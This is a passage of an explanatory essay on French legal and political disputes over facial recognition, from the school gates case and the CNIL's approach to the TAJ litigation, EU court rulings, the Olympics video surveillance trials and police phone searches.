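- **Consent:** The region planned to rely on a form signed by pupils, or by the parents of minors. Pupils are under the authority of the school, and the judges found that a signature alone did not guarantee a free and informed choice.
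- **Proportionality:** The region had not shown that faster, safer entry checks were an important public interest, or that badges, with video surveillance if necessary, would not work well enough.

La Quadrature du Net's *First Success Against Facial Recognition in France* interprets the ruling on consent to mean that pupils' consent cannot be free. The judges found only that the region had not provided sufficient safeguards, which leaves open whether better ones might have satisfied them. The region also lost on proportionality, partly because it had not argued the point. The associations failed to overturn the council's approval of the agreements with Cisco, because outsiders have to challenge a public contract in a separate type of lawsuit.

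Supporters of the CNIL's approach can find much support in this case. The regulator identified the legal problem, the court reached the same view on proportionality, and no pupil passed through the gates. The region's own defence shows that a non-binding opinion was enough to hold up the trial.

La Quadrature du Net can reply that the CNIL took two years from Muselier's first letter to give that opinion. Part of the delay may have been the region's fault, since the associations said it had voted without an impact assessment. The associations had been in court for eight months when the opinion came. This does not prove that the lawsuit prompted the CNIL to act, since the region was already waiting for its answer, but the lawsuit did remove a decision that the region still wanted to revive. Case-by-case control will miss projects that nobody hears about if it depends on associations finding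 the documents and paying for a lawyer.

The schools were also an easy case because the people concerned were mostly children, a badge was an obvious alternative, and no specific law authorised the gates. A government trial, authorised by law, to find a terrorist suspect in a station would have been a much harder test of the CNIL's conditions, but none took place.

The ruling did not end automated surveillance at schools in Nice. The city later used algorithmic video surveillance on cameras at school entrances. Because the software was different, the CNIL and the courts had to examine the matter again. The CNIL issued an opinion in May 2025, which the city asked the Conseil d'État to annul. In its *Nice* ruling, the Conseil d'État held that existing law did not permit this use either.

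## Technopolice's case for a ban, and how it fared

On 19 December 2019, the day of the colloquium at the National Assembly, La Quadrature du Net published an open letter demanding a ban. About 80 organisations signed it, including Technopolice, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, unions of magistrates and lawyers, free-software companies, charities that help migrants, the Communist Party and the parliamentary group of the left-wing party La France insoumise.

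### What the signatories wanted to ban

Solidaires Informatique's *Lettre commune : Interdisez la reconnaissance faciale sécuritaire* (2019) asked Parliament and the government to ban every *usage sécuritaire* of present or future systems, which APC's English version, *Open Letter* (2019), translates as use "for security and surveillance purposes". The letter did not define the phrase, but it named the TAJ and the PARAFE border gates as systems already in place. The ban would therefore have ended police searches of the TAJ as well as preventing new trials, and it might also have closed the gates.

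For private uses, such as unlocking a phone or logging in to a website, they asked only for limits and stronger data protection. They thought these uses were getting people used to mass surveillance. At the colloquium, Arthur Messaud of La Quadrature du Net gave another reason, which was that people who use their faces for convenience may also be helping to train software for other purposes. He said that Orange's login app, Mobile Connect, made users agree to this when they consented to facial recognition, but admitted he did not know whether such software would end up in police drones.

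The signatories argued that facial recognition would allow constant, invisible surveillance of public space and abolish anonymity. They said it would give the state a power it would be tempted to abuse against political opponents and "certain populations". These objections don't depend on how often the software makes mistakes, so a trial of the kind Cédric O wanted could not have settled them.

They also rejected the CNIL's method of judging each use separately. They wrote that security uses were disproportionate "by essence" and that no authority could keep track of all the new ones. They did not defend the first claim, which is hard to sustain for every use because police could run the same software to find a kidnapper or a shoplifter.

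More evidence supports their practical objection. The CNIL grew from 225 staff in 2020 to 298 in 2024, but in December 2023 it told the European Commission that its resources were still insufficient. These figures come from a report on French policing and data protection by the digital rights network EDRi (2026), co-written by a lawyer who has represented La Quadrature du Net in court.

La Quadrature du Net has since gone further, calling for a total ban on using facial recognition in France in *Reconnaissance faciale et contrôle d'identité* (2026), its guide to people's rights when police photograph them. Taken literally, that would include using it to unlock a phone. Biometric Update's *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny* describes the aim more narrowly, as a complete ban on police use.

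### Messaud's argument from absolute necessity

At the colloquium, Messaud argued that Parliament hardly needed to ban security uses of facial recognition because the law already did. He took the test of absolute necessity in Article 10 of the Police directive to mean that the police could use the technology only if they had no alternative. Every use presented that afternoon made existing work easier, by saving police time, making suspects simpler to follow or speeding up border checks. Since people were already doing that work, he argued, an alternative existed and the proposals were illegal. He said that a school that needed its entrance watched could hire staff.

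According to Renaissance Numérique, he insisted that this was a question of absolute necessity, not proportionality. On his reading, even a very large benefit could not justify a system if people could do the job without it.

In arguing for such a strict law, Messaud also said that police and intelligence services had abused their powers against ethnic minorities and activists, such as the *gilets jaunes* (yellow vest protesters) and animal rights campaigners. He argued that the government would like to go further against its opponents but could not, because police officers "are not supermen". Staffing limits how many people the state can follow, and facial recognition would remove that limit.

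Messaud thus feared the same saving in labour that attracted the interior ministry. He had a point, because a government can change a rule much faster than it can recruit thousands of officers. But a shortage of officers protects violent criminals as well as protesters, and he did not say how society should weigh the two.

John Frank, Microsoft's vice-president for European public affairs, gave an example that does not fit Messaud's argument. After the nerve agent attack on Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, police had 12,000 hours of video to examine. Frank said they could not have identified the two Russian agents without software. He did not specify what the software did, so this is weak evidence for facial recognition in particular. It does show that people may take too long to do a job for the result to be useful, even if they could do it in principle.

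Jean Lessi replied that the CNIL had not yet seen every use, which pointed to the same weakness. Messaud had asserted that no case would ever pass the test, but his argument covered only the proposals he had heard.

### Tréguer's argument about people in hiding

Félix Tréguer had made a related argument three months earlier, in September 2019, to people who wanted the technology. He and a colleague from La Quadrature du Net spoke about the "social acceptability" of facial recognition at the gendarmerie's headquarters. Their audience included police officials, prefects, scientists and manufacturers. A colonel also presented his note on permanent identity checks at the meeting.

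Tréguer recalls that the two activists asked the audience to imagine their grandparents living in the early 1940s with this technology everywhere. The grandparents could not have hidden for long, the activists argued, and so could not have organised networks to resist the Nazis.

Cédric O's appeal for trust in institutions does not answer Tréguer's question about what would happen if those institutions failed. But Tréguer's argument is hard to limit to facial recognition. Phone records and identity files would also have endangered people in hiding, and few people want to abolish all such records. A dictatorship could also repeal a ban on facial recognition immediately.

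It could not install cameras and photograph the population so quickly. Tréguer counts about 90,000 cameras on French streets and roads, and notes that the state already holds photographs of suspects, of many foreigners, and of everyone with an identity card or passport. His example is therefore a better argument for keeping those files small than for banning one way of searching them.

### The lawsuit over the TAJ

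In August 2020, La Quadrature du Net challenged the TAJ before the Conseil d'État. It argued, much as Messaud had, that the police could use facial recognition only when they had no other way to pursue an investigation, and that this condition was never met in practice.

The Conseil d'État had already heard a similar argument about GendNotes, an app in which gendarmes could record sensitive information. La Quadrature du Net said that paper notebooks worked well enough. Alexandre Lallet, the *rapporteur public*, who gives the court an independent opinion on each case, replied that on this reasoning "no automated processing will ever be necessary". The court ruled against the association in April 2021 and, according to EDRi, implicitly accepted Lallet's view. His objection is a real one, because someone with a pen and unlimited time can do much of what a database does. But Article 10 covers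 only sensitive data, so Messaud's reading would still let the police automate a great deal.

On 26 April 2022, the Conseil d'État rejected the TAJ case too. The judges reasoned that, with several million suspects in the file, officers could not compare a photograph with all of them by hand, let alone as reliably as a well-configured algorithm. They said such comparisons "may prove absolutely necessary" for finding offenders and preventing breaches of public order, both of which served constitutional principles. They concluded that storing the photographs in searchable form met the test of absolute necessity.

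La Quadrature du Net called this circular because one form of mass surveillance had made another necessary. The state had built a file too large for people to search, and the court had treated its size as a reason to let software search it.

The criticism is largely fair, but the ruling also exposes a gap in Messaud's argument. People cannot replace software for searching millions of photographs, but to find an offender the police may have witnesses, fingerprints or phone records, which may be enough in some cases. The judges chose searching photographs as the goal, which made software look indispensable. They also justified a general permission to store suspects' faces in searchable form by what "may prove" necessary in some investigations.

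According to La Quadrature du Net, the court did not deny that police had abused the TAJ, but said that complaints about particular abuses should go to the CNIL and other judges. The association replied that police made more than 1,000 searches a day and the CNIL could not possibly check them all. It concluded that it should in future challenge actual police practices, along with the files and cameras that made facial recognition seem necessary.

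In September 2022, Technopolice filed three complaints with the CNIL on behalf of 15,248 people: one about the TAJ, one about the national file of identity documents, and one about video surveillance. The TAJ complaint covered both the mass collection of records and what Technopolice called the illegal and routine use of facial recognition. According to the association, the CNIL rejected the video surveillance complaint in May 2024 because towns were responsible for the cameras, not the interior ministry, which the complaint had named.

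### "Absolute" and "strict" necessity

Messaud's argument sounds stronger in French than in English. The French version of Article 10 requires *nécessité absolue* ("absolute necessity"), which suggests that there must be no other way, while the English version allows processing only where "strictly necessary", which suggests a demanding check. Both versions are official, so the EU's Court of Justice has to give them a single meaning.

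The court did so in January 2023, nine months after the French ruling. Judging a Bulgarian case, it held that the police must have no less intrusive way to achieve their aim "just as effectively". It also required particularly strict checks that they were processing as little data as possible, and told courts to consider how important the aim was.

On this reading, a human alternative rules out facial recognition only if the alternative works about as well. Messaud's argument therefore holds for the school gates, where a badge would have worked about as well, but not for every search after a serious crime. The Conseil d'État's reasoning is also weak because, as EDRi points out, the EU judges did not include the amount of data among the reasons for finding a system necessary.

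In a further ruling, on 19 March 2026, the EU court held that police may not systematically collect biometric data from everyone they suspect. They must decide in each case whether collection is strictly necessary and give reasons, or the penalty for refusing is invalid. The case began in May 2020, when Paris police detained a man for organising a demonstration without notice and he refused to be fingerprinted or photographed. A court acquitted him of the underlying offence but convicted him of the refusal, according to *A police authority may, in a criminal investigation, collect biometric data* (2026), a summary by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

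This ruling is about taking photographs, so it does not stop the police from searching those they already have. But it makes it harder to justify the TAJ by its size, because many of the suspects in it may be there without anyone having considered whether their photographs were necessary. The ruling is only a partial victory for the campaign, since the EU court required more case-by-case judgements. The signatories had asked for a ban because they did not trust such judgements.

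### What became of the trials

Cédric O had hoped to test facial recognition at the 2024 Paris Olympics, but shortly before the 2022 presidential election he acknowledged that the political conditions were not right. "Priority has been given to other issues", he said, citing the context and the sensitivity of the subject. He also blamed "libertarian NGOs" for creating a climate of "psychosis". His complaint is fairly good evidence that opponents had made a trial politically difficult, although it does not show how much Technopolice contributed.

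Some senators still wanted exceptions in time for the Games, and proposed a Sénat bill to let the authorities use biometric technology in exceptional cases under strict control. The government chose algorithmic video surveillance instead. The Olympics law of 2023 allowed trials of this technology until 31 March 2025 at sports, leisure and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, and in nearby areas and public transport. The law excluded facial recognition and any other use of biometric data.

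A decree of August 2023 listed eight things the software could detect: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, intrusions into restricted areas, people who had fallen, crowd movements, overcrowding and fires. During the debates on the law, the sports minister, Amélie Oudéa-Castéra, told Parliament that the government did not want biometric identification "either now or in the future".

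Technopolice feared that trials would become permanent whatever their results, and the Olympics trial provides some evidence for that fear. In a 2023 report for the Assemblée nationale, Gosselin and Latombe wanted the system's effectiveness evaluated before anyone considered making it permanent. According to EDRi, the government proposed extending the trial to 2027 in May 2024, when the trial had barely begun and nobody had evaluated it. The Conseil constitutionnel struck down the extension on procedural grounds. Parliament then extended the trial to 31 December 2027 in its law on the 2030 Winter Olympics, although Tréguer describes the results as inconclusive.

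A government that asks to extend a trial before seeing the results has not met the CNIL's condition that organisers should not assume the outcome, even though a trial with an end date is not yet a permanent system.

The public could not always challenge the surveillance in time. On 25 July 2024, the Paris police prefect authorised algorithmic surveillance from the next day until 11 August, but published the order only on 30 July. After La Quadrature du Net complained, the CNIL reminded the interior ministry of its duty to publish such orders and closed the case.

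### Real-time facial recognition returns

Citing an investigation by Disclose, Tréguer writes that while ministers in Paris were promising to exclude facial recognition, French negotiators in Brussels were pressing other governments to loosen the EU's planned AI Act for the police. The final act bans real-time facial recognition by the police in principle but makes exceptions, for example to prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in certain serious crimes. French police would still need a national law to use these exceptions.

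In May 2025 Gérald Darmanin, by then justice minister, announced a working group to prepare such a law, although he had said in 2022, as interior minister, that he opposed facial recognition. A few days after the announcement, his successor at the interior ministry, Bruno Retailleau, called for "highly regulated" real-time use in criminal investigations.

This reversal supports the campaign's distrust of political promises, but it is poor evidence that trials lead to permanent systems, because France had never held the facial recognition trial that O proposed when ministers returned to the idea.

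### Facial recognition on police phones

Meanwhile, the police had begun using facial recognition in the street by other means. Since 2022, the secure phones issued to police and gendarmes have included software for searching the TAJ by face. In March 2026, Disclose reported that officers were using it during identity checks. One man, Ahmed, said an officer photographed him while he was sitting on a public bench in Marseille, and that his identity appeared on the phone within minutes. Disclose put the number of photographs in the TAJ at 16.9 million, about twice as many as in 2018.

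Officers were searching with a still photograph rather than scanning live video, though Biometric Update described this in its headline as real-time facial recognition. La Quadrature du Net considers these checks illegal because the TAJ is reserved for criminal investigations and only specially authorised officers may consult it. A 2022 internal police circular also forbids facial recognition during identity checks.

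Étienne Drouard, the K&L Gates lawyer who opposed a special law, had predicted something like this at the 2019 colloquium. He said that once society accepts as legitimate a place where data is collected, nobody has ever resisted the temptation to use the data for something else. The TAJ fits his description better than any trial, since nobody presented the phone software as an experiment and Parliament did not vote on it.

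The episode also shows a weakness in the campaign's call for a ban. The circular was already a ban, and officers could ignore it because they carried the software with them. To work, another ban would need to remove the software, or at least make every search traceable to an investigation.

The disclosures led deputies to send the interior minister written questions, including Bénard's *Utilisation illégale de la reconnaissance faciale et fichage de la population*. In another question, published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy wrote that several officers had received no recent instruction to stop.

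Parliament has not adopted the ban that the signatories asked for in 2019. In November 2020 the National Assembly rejected a narrower ban, covering images from police body cameras. Martin, Panot and colleagues proposed a general ban in April 2025, in *Proposition de loi visant à l'interdiction de la reconnaissance faciale*, and the bill went to the law committee. A rival bill before the National Assembly would let the government authorise biometric software by decree, after consulting the CNIL or, for some uses, the body that oversees intelligence surveillance.

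In January 2020, Laurent Nuñez said experiments were probably the wisest way forward. He became interior minister in October 2025, and in March 2026 the ministry proposed extending algorithmic video surveillance beyond what the law on the 2030 Games allowed. The CNIL reprimanded the interior and justice ministries in October 2024 over inaccurate records in the TAJ, but by May 2026 it had not ruled on the 2022 complaint about facial recognition in the file.
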